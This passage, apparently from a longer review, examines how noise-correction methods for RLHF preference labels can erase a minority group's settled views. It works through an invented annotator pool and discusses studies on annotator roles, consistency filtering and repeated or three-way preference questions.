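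The weights are valid only if annotators err independently given the true label, and members of B do not. When one member of B departs from the consensus label, the chance that another does too is 65%, compared with 26% under independence. Under independence, three members of B would all depart from the label on about 2% of pairs, but in this pool they do so on 15%. The method treats each of these cases as three separate errors that coincide by chance, although nearly all of them come from one shared view.

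An analyst who knew that the pool contained two views would interpret the five votes differently. When two members of A choose one reply and three members of B choose the other, there is a 95% chance that the pair is contested. There is a 5% chance that the groups agree and B's choice reflects their shared view, and a 0.5% chance that the groups agree and all three members of B chose by mistake. The model that gives a probability of 0.78 in favour of A's view leaves out the possibility that the pair is contested, which is the most likely explanation.

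The data contain some evidence for the second view. Two members of B agree with each other on 82% of all pairs, the same rate as two members of A. If B's members made independent errors at a rate of 26%, they would agree on only 62%. A method that estimates one error rate per group cannot represent this difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) filters annotators by their inconsistency. A similar measure, of how often annotators contradict themselves, would give both groups the same score.

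### Correcting each label separately

The corrected loss that Wang and colleagues use, unlike some other forms of correction, does not merge the votes into an inferred consensus. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) shows that using this loss amounts to training on corrected labels, which follow the same formula as CleanRM's converted ratings. With an error rate of $e$ in both directions, a share $s$ of labels for one reply becomes $(s-e)/(1-2e)$.

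The same correction can be applied to B's labels alone, with B's error rate of 26%. On contested pairs, 10% of B's labels favour A's preferred reply, and the corrected share is $(0.10-0.26)/0.48 = -0.33$. On agreed pairs, 90% of B's labels favour the shared choice, and the corrected share is 1.33. Neither number can be a probability, which is a sign that the model is wrong. B's members depart from the label 10% of the time on agreed pairs and 90% of the time on contested pairs, not at the single 26% rate the model assumes. The two mistakes cancel in the average, since $0.8 \times 1.33 + 0.2 \times (-0.33) = 1$, so an analyst who checked only the average would miss them.

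Liu caps impossible values at 0 and 1, so B's labels count as unanimous support for B's preferred reply on every contested pair. Combining B's corrected labels with A's leaves B's view about as well represented as it was before. The overall share for A's reply on these pairs is 0.70 with the cap and 0.60 without it, compared with 0.66 in the raw data.

That result supports group-specific correction, but it depends on using a single error rate for all topics. If developers estimate B's rate on religious topics alone, the corrected share of B's labels is $(0.10-0.90)/(1-1.80) = 1$, and all of B's contested labels have changed sides. Liu follows the usual assumption that the two error rates add up to less than one, so that labels are positively related to the truth. Developers who enforce this assumption would avoid the inversion, and an estimate that violates it would be a good reason to look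 for a second view.

### From labels to rewards

A pooled reward fitted to the raw comparisons still partly reflects B's view. On contested pairs, the share of choices for A's preferred reply is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$. If developers instead train on the label inferred from seven members of A and three of B, the label has a probability of 0.9998 even when all ten people are weighted equally, which implies a reward gap of 8.8.

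Under the same conditions as for the grieving user, with $\tau = 1$, the finished model writes B's preferred reply 34% of the time if developers train on the raw comparisons, but only about once in 6,600 responses if they train on the inferred label. A weaker penalty would make B's reply rare in both cases, but developers who used the raw comparisons could still see from the small reward gap that the pair is contested, and act on that. After correction, the pair resembles one in which a reply is plainly wrong.

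Huang and colleagues argue that their reliability scores allow for difficulty, so that someone who labelled many ambiguous comparisons isn't unfairly penalized. This is plausible for pairs whose inferred label remains uncertain, because disagreeing with such a label counts only partly against an annotator. The allowance doesn't help B on a contested pair that most of A has rated, since the inferred label there is nearly certain and every dissenting vote counts in full. Huang and colleagues also found that most annotators with scores below 0.4 on the MultiPref dataset had labelled very few comparisons. A low score can therefore reflect sparse data as well as carelessness or a different view.

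Inversion can also happen during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe a method that estimates the probability $w$ that each recorded preference is correct. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model being trained currently gives to the recorded preference, and $\eta$ the annotator's estimated reliability. Then

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The recorded preference gets a weight of $w$ in training and the opposite preference gets $1-w$. If a member of B with a reliability of 0.74 chooses the reply about faith after the model has learned to give that choice a probability of 0.05, the formula gives a $w$ of 0.13, so training pushes mostly towards the other reply. The annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over all their labels, so the low weight reduces it, and their next dissenting label has even less effect.

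Cao and colleagues intend this for misclicks and careless labels, and their examples of low-confidence labels include choices that are off-task or don't fit the prompt. They tested the method on MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The method rated most annotators as reliable but discounted the labels of a sizeable number of others. The experiment doesn't show whether those others were careless or shared a view. In a separate check, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, but the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added synthetic noise, not the consistent disagreement of a group.

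*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats the removal of minority preferences as a goal. It acknowledges that people's choices between images can differ because of "pure mistakes" or because of subjective understanding, and it counts noisy labels as one kind of minority preference. Its method identifies which label is more consistent with the general public, to correct the "negative influence of minority preferences". This aim is coherent for a product that should please most people, but a change that counts as an improvement by that standard could make the product worse for people with minority tastes.

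No published experiment seems to have tested group-specific correction on a reward model with real annotators. The studies by Huang's and Cao's teams come closest, but both estimate reliability for individuals or annotation slots and report overall win rates. A direct test would train reward models with and without the group error rates, then compare how well they predict new choices by members of the smaller group. For now, the evidence for erasure in reward models consists of arithmetic and simulations.

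### What simulated crowds show

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They labelled 500 items, each with two possible labels and five annotations. The two groups held different true opinions on a chosen share of the items, and annotators also gave random labels at individual rates that averaged up to 25%. Majority voting and four statistical methods, including Dawid-Skene and Learning from Crowds, all recovered the majority's opinions well, but became less accurate about the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items.

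Part of this result is unavoidable, because when two groups hold opposite opinions on 40% of the items, a method that infers one label per item and always matches the majority can match the minority on only 60%. The estimates of annotators' competence are more informative. MACE assumes that annotators either give the one true label or answer without regard to it, and the correlation between its estimates and actual competence was 0.58. Ivey and colleagues conclude that practitioners could easily believe they had hired poor annotators when they had good ones who disagreed.

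Their own model, NUTMEG, gives each item a separate true label for each group and counts annotators as unreliable only when they disagree with their own group's label. Its correlation was 0.81, and it recovered most of the minority's opinions. But it needs enough annotators from the smaller group. When that group supplied 30% of the pool, five annotations per item were enough for 92% accuracy about its opinions, but at 10%, it would need more than 15. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed, so it can make the opposite mistake of treating errors as a group's view.

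A minority can also show up without any information about who belongs to it. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) trains simulated robots on preferences from a crowd of unknown reliability. It records each choice between two clips of behaviour as +1 or −1 and calculates the covariance between every pair of users' choices. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each user a weight, and the weighted sum of the votes decides the label. Users who often agree with the rest of the crowd get high weights. The paper assumes that users make independent errors and that a majority, such as 51%, shares one idea of good behaviour.

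If the crowd is large, the spectral method discounts B's votes when it uses all the pairs in the invented pool, giving members of B about 78% of the weight of members of A. When it uses only the contested pairs, it gives the two groups weights of equal size and opposite signs, which inverts B's votes. But the calculation also reveals the two groups.

The original work on this method showed that the weights could expose a "cartel", a small group that tries to steer the crowd away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as a minority that consistently gives different feedback from the majority, for example because it has other goals. The mathematics is the same for saboteurs and for people with different preferences, so a developer cannot tell from the weights which they have found.

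To test detection, the team simulated 15 users who compared clips of a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the users' weights fell into two groups divided at about zero, so the minority's votes counted for little or in reverse. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer distinguished the two groups. By then the robot had learned both to move forward and to jump, so clips that were better on one goal were usually better on the other, and the users no longer disagreed.

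In a larger simulation, 110 users wanted speed and 40 wanted height. A clustering method found the two groups from the weights at 25,000 steps without being given the number of groups. Labels then inferred separately within each cluster were wrong for about 1% of the minority's comparisons and none of the majority's. At 100,000 steps, the clustering found only one group. The weights therefore reveal a minority only if its goals conflict with the majority's on the comparisons users are given, and a dataset with few questions about religion could easily hide a religious split.

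Chhan and colleagues suggest that developers could learn a separate reward for each cluster, but they leave open how to combine those rewards. Their test also had advantages that real annotation lacks. The simulated groups had sharply defined goals, and every simulated user labelled every comparison, whereas in most preference datasets each annotator sees only a small fraction of the comparisons.

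### Why correction fails more often in rare cases

Noise correction can harm minorities even when all disagreement comes from labelling mistakes. Liu studies neural networks that memorise their training labels. If a kind of example appears $l$ times, each time with a noisy label, such a network reproduces each label in proportion to how often it occurred. If trained with a corrected loss, it reproduces the corrected proportions.

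Suppose the error rate is 30% and a rare example has three labels, two of which are right. The correction raises the share of the right label from 67% to 92%. But if two of the three are wrong, it lowers the share of the right label from 33% to 8%. The correction exaggerates whichever label is in the majority, so it helps only if most of the labels are right. Liu proves that it improves on memorising the noisy labels with a probability of at least

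$$1 - e^{-2l\left(\frac12-\epsilon\right)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate and at least one label is wrong. For an example that appears 51 times, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is below 2%. For one that appears three times, the chance is 22%. Even an analyst who knows the exact error rate can't avoid this, because three labels are too few for errors to average out. Label smoothing, which mixes every label with an even split between the classes, is a more cautious option. Liu shows that it does better than loss correction when most of an example's labels are wrong, and worse when most are right.

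These are rare examples rather than rare annotators, but the two can coincide. For example, few users may ask about the mourning customs of a small religion, and few annotators may know them. Liu is particularly concerned about rare examples that come from historically disadvantaged populations. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss the harm, since each rare example contributes little to the average.

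*Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. The team divided a set of images into two groups by inverting some of them, with 30% of the images in the smaller group. They then flipped labels at random and trained classifiers with noise-robust methods. In the larger group, calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) remained stable as long as fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong. In the smaller group, it was sensitive to label errors even at low rates. The result supports Liu's concern about scarce data, but it does not test settled disagreement, because the flips were random and the groups consisted of images.

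Rare categories can also disappear when annotators' votes are combined into a single label. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared the majority's label with the least popular one on posts that annotators had sorted into types of sexism. Five types that are hard to spot and potentially more harmful, including threats and dehumanisation, made up 26% of the labels when the least popular label was used, but 11% when the majority's was used. Training made some of them even rarer. Condescending explanations made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data, but only 0.15% of the predictions of a model trained on majority labels.

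Some of those minority labels are surely mistakes. An expert examined 100 random disagreements from a second dataset, in which five people had judged whether each tweet was sexist. The expert found the minority label valid in 69% of them, meaning that its reasoning could be explained and justified. A common source of disagreement was compliments that rely on a stereotype, such as a tweet comparing women to delicate flowers. The test is generous, because an expert can often justify a label that the annotator chose by accident. Pandya and colleagues also make no claims about the annotators' own traits, so the dissenters need not belong to any one group. Still, if the figure is roughly right, treating every minority label as an error would be wrong in about two-thirds of these disagreements, and keeping them all would preserve mistakes in the rest.

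## Whether there is a right answer to measure errors against

An expert can call a minority label valid only after deciding what the label was supposed to record. Error rates depend on the same decision. In the invented pool, group B's error rate was 26% because the method compared B's labels with a consensus that matched group A's view. Suppose the developers have a written policy on religious replies that matches B's view. Measured against that policy, the same labels would give B an error rate of 10% and A an error rate of 26%, the reverse of the rates measured against the consensus.

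The right standard depends on what the annotators are there to do, and Steve Coyne distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under the extension account, annotators stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule them. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model this way in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

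Under the evidence account, annotators may know something that the designers don't, so their judgments give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Annotators can supply evidence about opinion by estimating what other people think, or by giving their own views as a representative sample.

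Under the authority account, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. A lone crowdworker lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also developers who have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

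Coyne works out how developers should check labels under each account, but he doesn't discuss error rates for annotator groups. The last column of the table is an inference from his accounts.

| Role of the annotators | Coyne on checking their labels | What a group's error rate would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Compare with the designers' own labels, or check that annotators agree | Distance from the designers' policy |
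| Give evidence about a fact | Check that annotators agree | Accuracy, if the reference labels are correct |
| Give evidence about community opinion | Don't expect agreement | Distance from the majority's opinion |
| Exercise authority | Don't expect agreement | Distance from the winning side |

In the last two rows, disagreement with the consensus is not an error unless annotators are estimating other people's opinions, such as whether most people would laugh at a joke. Annotators can still slip by choosing against their own settled view. On the contested pairs in the invented pool, 66% of choices favoured A's preferred reply. If developers know that everyone slips 10% of the time, they can correct this share to $(0.66 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.70$. This is exactly A's share of the pool, so the correction removes the slips and leaves B's view intact.

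Coyne also suggests that when a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, the evidence and authority accounts may call for extra weighting by group. Such weights could raise a minority's influence, whereas error rates measured against the consensus lower it.

### Four annotation tasks

The right answer to a factual question, such as who was president of South Africa on a given day, doesn't depend on who labels it, so a group's error rate can measure its accuracy. But the reference labels have to come from a reliable source, and a consensus of crowdworkers may not be one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors and carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors, and missed more in assertive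 responses. If one annotator group is less easily swayed by a confident tone, a method that treats the consensus as correct will count some of that group's correct labels as errors and overestimate its error rate.

Some questions have a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US election, but still leave open whether the chatbot should answer at all. Coyne assigns the choice between answering and refusing to the authority account, because that choice calls for democratic input.

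When a company's content policy sets the standard, annotators' errors can be measured against it. Outside factual questions, this is the best case for group-specific correction. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labeling to a set policy prescriptive annotation, in contrast to descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators themselves believe. The paper recommends noise-detection methods for finding annotators' errors under the prescriptive approach.

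Annotators need to know a labeling policy before anyone can fairly measure their errors against it. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time on average. The second group received detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 73% of the time, no more than the first group. An error rate for annotators like those in the third group would largely measure how much their own views differ from a policy they have never seen.

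*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI defined categories for its content filter, such as hateful content and self-harm, and held regular sessions with annotators to settle unclear cases. The team measured annotators' accuracy against the labels of its internal auditors, which it treated as the truth. It also looked for noise much as confident learning does, by flagging labels that disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other examples. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged labels, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators labelled all the flagged examples again. People therefore checked the labels against the policy before any of them changed, which a purely statistical correction does not require.

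Markov and colleagues admit that they designed the categories around data from a largely US context. They also warn that majority votes can mute the opinions of marginalised people, and that this is worse when the resulting system moderates content about those people. Both points are compatible with their method. If the policy overlooks a kind of harm, more accurate labels will reproduce the omission, so the designers have to change the policy.

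More recent systems make the designers' role explicit. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reads a written policy each time it classifies a text, and the developer using the model chooses that policy. Human labels still matter, since OpenAI trained an internal version by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that reads a policy.

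The question "Is this offensive to the people it describes?" asks for evidence about the described group's opinion. Suppose two members of that group find a post offensive and eight outsiders don't. The majority label is "not offensive", but the outsiders were only estimating how others would feel, while the group members were reporting how they felt. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators.

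Group error rates can help here if developers measure outsiders against the described group's own answers. But that group may be divided. If 60% of its members find a post offensive, the 40% who don't are not mistaken, and the best label is the percentage. Two insiders are far too few to estimate that percentage. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture of beliefs about a single item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds.

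An annotator who is asked "Which reply do you prefer?" and chooses the reply about faith is not wrong about anything. Coyne writes that developers need not treat such a question as a request for evidence and can treat it as an invitation to exercise authority. They could also treat the answers as a survey of opinion. In either case, the consensus does not determine which answers are correct.

A company may still want the final say over its chatbot's style, and Coyne accepts this, partly on grounds of property rights. In that case, the company should ask annotators which reply fits its guidelines. If it asks which reply they prefer, it shouldn't count departures from its own taste as errors, because it didn't ask them to judge by that taste.

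For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to sensitive prompts by their own preferences. A model then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. A developer who treated the Spec as the right answer would have reported an error rate of about 20%, but OpenAI used the disagreements to look for possible changes to the Spec. It adopted some changes and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants seem to have provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority, since OpenAI made the final decisions.

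### Which minority judgments deserve weight

Some minority judgments are mistaken or hostile. Suppose one annotator in ten thinks that slurs against immigrants are harmless and labels them that way every time. Those labels would be consistent, but that isn't enough reason to give them weight.

Coyne limits authority to reasonable views of the value in question, such as harmfulness. That rules out the extreme cases, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. If the designers decide case by case, after seeing the labels, they are again extending their own judgment while appearing to defer to the public.

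The four tasks suggest firmer grounds for giving a minority extra weight. On a factual question, its members deserve it if they know more about the subject, and on a question about offence, if they belong to the group described. On a question about preferences, they deserve it because the replies will affect them. The annotators who approve of slurs have no special authority on whether those slurs offend immigrants.

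*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds an argument from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who believed that judges should be less willing to follow the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. Applied to annotation, this principle would protect people whose rights a majority's choice could violate. It would do little for people who merely dislike a chatbot's cheerful tone, though their preference could still count in proportion to their numbers.

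A group error rate is a poor way to enforce whatever limits developers choose, because it discounts the judgments of every member of the group, including those who don't hold the objectionable view, and usually on every topic. A written rule that excludes approval of slurs affects fewer unobjectionable judgments, and others can dispute it.

The opposite objection is that the designers' policy is itself one group's view. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that annotation practices present Western norms as universal and that it is a fallacy to treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose biases developers must clean away. The claim about annotators goes too far for questions of fact and written policy, where they do make mistakes. The objection is stronger when designers call their policy the truth and a group's distance from it "bias".

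Munir and colleagues also describe workers in the Global South who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, for fear of losing pay. A low error rate for these workers would therefore not show that they share the policy's values. Under the extension account, guessing what the client wants is the job, but it becomes a serious problem when developers present the labels as the public's view. Coyne warns that developers who do this can appear to shift responsibility onto annotators while keeping control themselves.

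Written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge the chosen standard, as Röttger and colleagues point out, if the company publishes them. A representative body could instead write the rules. Coyne describes a version of this called Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public chooses principles and a language model applies them. Departures from those principles would then be errors by a standard the public had set. But a minority can lose at this stage too, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that a collective constitution left out one group's values.

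### Splitting the task

A single comparison of two replies can involve facts, company policy, tone and religion. Coyne therefore recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the annotators, instructions, checks and aggregation method to suit each. For group-specific correction, this would mean using error rates for factual accuracy and policy violations, and keeping disagreements about preference in the data.

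A single quality score can hide mistakes that a separate accuracy label would record. When Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with separate error labels, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

However, people find it hard to judge one dimension at a time. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. The annotators still marked more factual errors in them. Similarly, religious annotators who dislike the secular reply to the grieving user might rate it as less accurate, and their preference would then look like error in the accuracy labels. Precise instructions and trained annotators could reduce this effect, though probably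 not remove it.

Recombining judgments that have been split into parts is also difficult. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Some participants said whether an item broke the rule. Others never saw the rule and only said whether the item had features it prohibited, such as high sugar content. Logically the two methods should give the same results, but the second counted more items as violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Training a model on the feature labels reduced its accuracy at judging violations by as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise. They conclude that such judgments can't be neatly divided into facts and rules. Their experiment split up a single rule, whereas Coyne wants to separate different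 values, so it doesn't refute his proposal, but it does suggest that developers should ask people directly whether something violates a policy instead of inferring this from a checklist of features.

Coyne acknowledges that his proposal needs more computation and leaves open how much each dimension should count. Suppose seven of ten people prefer a reply that contains a factual error. The preference labels give the inaccurate reply an advantage of 0.85, and the accuracy labels give the accurate reply an advantage of 2. With equal weights, the accurate reply wins by 1.15. If accuracy gets a quarter of the weight that preference gets, the inaccurate reply wins by 0.35. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether the weights, too, should be set by the designers, by evidence or by the public.

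Separating mistakes from disagreement is most practical for facts and policy violations, because developers can check those labels against an independent source. Preferences are harder, partly because annotators may interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer questions would remove some of that confusion, but the remaining labels would still mix mistakes with lasting disagreement, and no independent source can separate the two.

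## Whether data can separate mistakes from settled disagreement

One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange three times. A user typed "Hello", the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help, and the reply got scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues use this case to argue that many annotations don't express a preference. People who want to correct labels assume a true preference lies behind each one, and people who want to preserve disagreement assume each label expresses a view. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should test whether a preference exists before doing either.

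The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers close to random. Many respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot, and it may depend on how the question is worded.

### Labels without a preference behind them

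Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Remove it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
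| Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps not fully formed | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent disagreement |

Misreading a reply is a slip. A second look can't correct a non-attitude, because the annotator has no settled choice to return to.

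To tell the four apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people answer consistently when they see the same item at another time, the same content reworded, or the same two replies in reverse order. They also propose comparing a person's answers to different items about the same value.

On PRISM, the researchers looked for near-identical items that one annotator had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 contained the same reply to the same prompt, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between replies. The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These counts describe only the inconsistent cases, not annotations in general, and they depend on the researchers' view of whether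 anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the four cases about contested values.

### What filtering by consistency removes

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings of those two prompts differed by 15 points. Either the wording swayed many people, or the prompts differed in substance in a way that the researcher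 who paired them missed.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results support smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To measure changes in verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Still, changing about one verdict in nine would matter for a safety filter.

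Filtering out inconsistent annotators also makes the labels stricter, because these annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65.

It isn't clear that these annotators were unreliable, though. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. But Li's team had deliberately written prompts at different levels of harm. Someone who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods therefore counts as less consistent than someone who gives 90 to every prompt on the theme, even if the first person would give exactly the same ratings next week. The filter may therefore remove people who pay attention to the details of a prompt.

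The removed annotators don't seem to come from any particular group. In a model of 97 annotators, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Women were slightly less consistent than men, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level, though small effects could go undetected in a sample of this size. Yet Li's team found that gender, education and politics helped predict how harmful people rated the prompts. Groups can evidently differ in their ratings without differing much in consistency, as one would expect if some of their disagreement is settled. The filter could still erase a view that isn't tied to any demographic group, in this case the view that fewer prompts are harmful.

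A defender of noise correction might answer that a statistical model with extra parameters for each annotator and item could account for all this. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but object that a single noise scale would treat an answer that reflects no preference the same as one that depends on the wording. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency leads to better reward models.

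### What an even split can mean

Most preference datasets don't allow these checks, because annotators must choose one of two replies and are asked only once. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) assume that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either reply. They prove that when the choices are also anonymous, such data determine nothing about the disagreement beyond the average preference on each pair.

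If half the annotators choose the religious reply to the grieving user and half choose the secular one, at least three very different pools of annotators could have produced that split.

| Pool | Choose the religious reply | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, changes their answer | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
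| Two opposed camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response depends on the pool. Developers can average out random wavering, but they should consider separate rewards for opposed camps. If nobody has a preference, they need a different question. Forced choices provide only the first two columns of figures, which are the same for all three pools, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the pools apart.

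A seven-to-three split is also ambiguous. It could arise if 70% of the pool always prefer the secular reply and 30% always prefer the other, or if 40% prefer the secular reply and the remaining 60% have no preference and divide evenly.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions separate camps from wavering. Let $p$ be the probability that a given person chooses the first reply, and let $P$ be the average of $p$ over the pool. Two people drawn at random disagree with probability $2P(1-P)$. One person who answers twice gives different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$, which averages to $2(P - \mathbb{E}[p^2])$ over the pool. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

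$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[p^2] - P^2\big) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Saravanan and colleagues call $\tau$ persistent disagreement. It is the variance between people in their average answer when one choice counts as +1 and the other as −1. That average is $2p-1$, so $\tau$ is four times the variance of $p$. Momentary wavering adds variation within each person's answers as well as between people, and the subtraction removes its effect.

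On the contested pairs in the invented pool, 66% of choices favour group A's preferred reply, so two random annotators disagree $2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34 = 44.9\%$ of the time. Each annotator departs from their group's view 10% of the time, so one person asked twice contradicts themselves $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. The difference of 26.9 percentage points makes $\tau$ 0.54. If everyone in a second pool chose A's reply with a probability of 0.66, anonymous choices from the two pools would look identical, but in the second pool both rates would be 44.9% and $\tau$ would be zero.

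The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's underlying tendency. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, random wavering will look like settled disagreement. A longer gap between the two answers makes this less likely but gives people time to change their minds, which can make a real difference of opinion look like noise.

Asking people the same question twice can't distinguish those who waver from those who have no preference, since both change their answer half the time. Letting people abstain or declare a tie directly measures how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers need both repeated questions and abstention to recover all three quantities: the average preference, the persistent disagreement and the share of answers that reflect no preference.

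They simulated comparisons in which the right response was to average out noise, to personalise or to ask again. The forced choices were equally uninformative in all three cases, and a rule that used only those choices did about as well as guessing. With either repeats or abstention added, the rule still confused two of the cases. With both, it was reliable. Since the data came from the team's own model, these tests confirm the mathematics but can't show how real annotators behave.

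The simulations also used 512 forced choices per comparison, far more than real datasets have, so developers would probably have to average the disagreement rates over many comparisons, such as all those about religion. The formula still works for such averages, but it then gives the persistent disagreement for the topic, not for any single comparison.

### Choosing among three replies

Another approach is to change the question so that a single answer reveals more. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which each person's score for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with opposite signs, the population splits evenly on every pair of replies. Even a dataset with every possible pair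 would then look like one from people who are indifferent between all replies.

Adding a third reply to the comparison can distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose a religious reply has a score of 2 for half the annotators and −2 for the rest, a secular reply has the reverse, and a neutral reply has a score of 0 for everyone. Under the three-way Bradley-Terry model, the religious and secular replies each get 44% of the choices and the neutral one gets 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each reply would get a third. The neutral reply ties with either of the others in a two-way vote, but does poorly in a three-way vote because it is almost nobody's favourite.

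Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing econometrics theorem to show that three-way choices can determine the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people and enough variety in the replies. The proof requires the weighted-sum model, which human preferences may not follow. The distribution also doesn't show who holds which preference, so developers who wanted error rates by group would still need to record annotators' traits. Linking several two-way choices to the same person would also reveal the opposing camps in this example, though Chidambaram and colleagues argue that a limited number of such choices per person can't determine the distribution in general.

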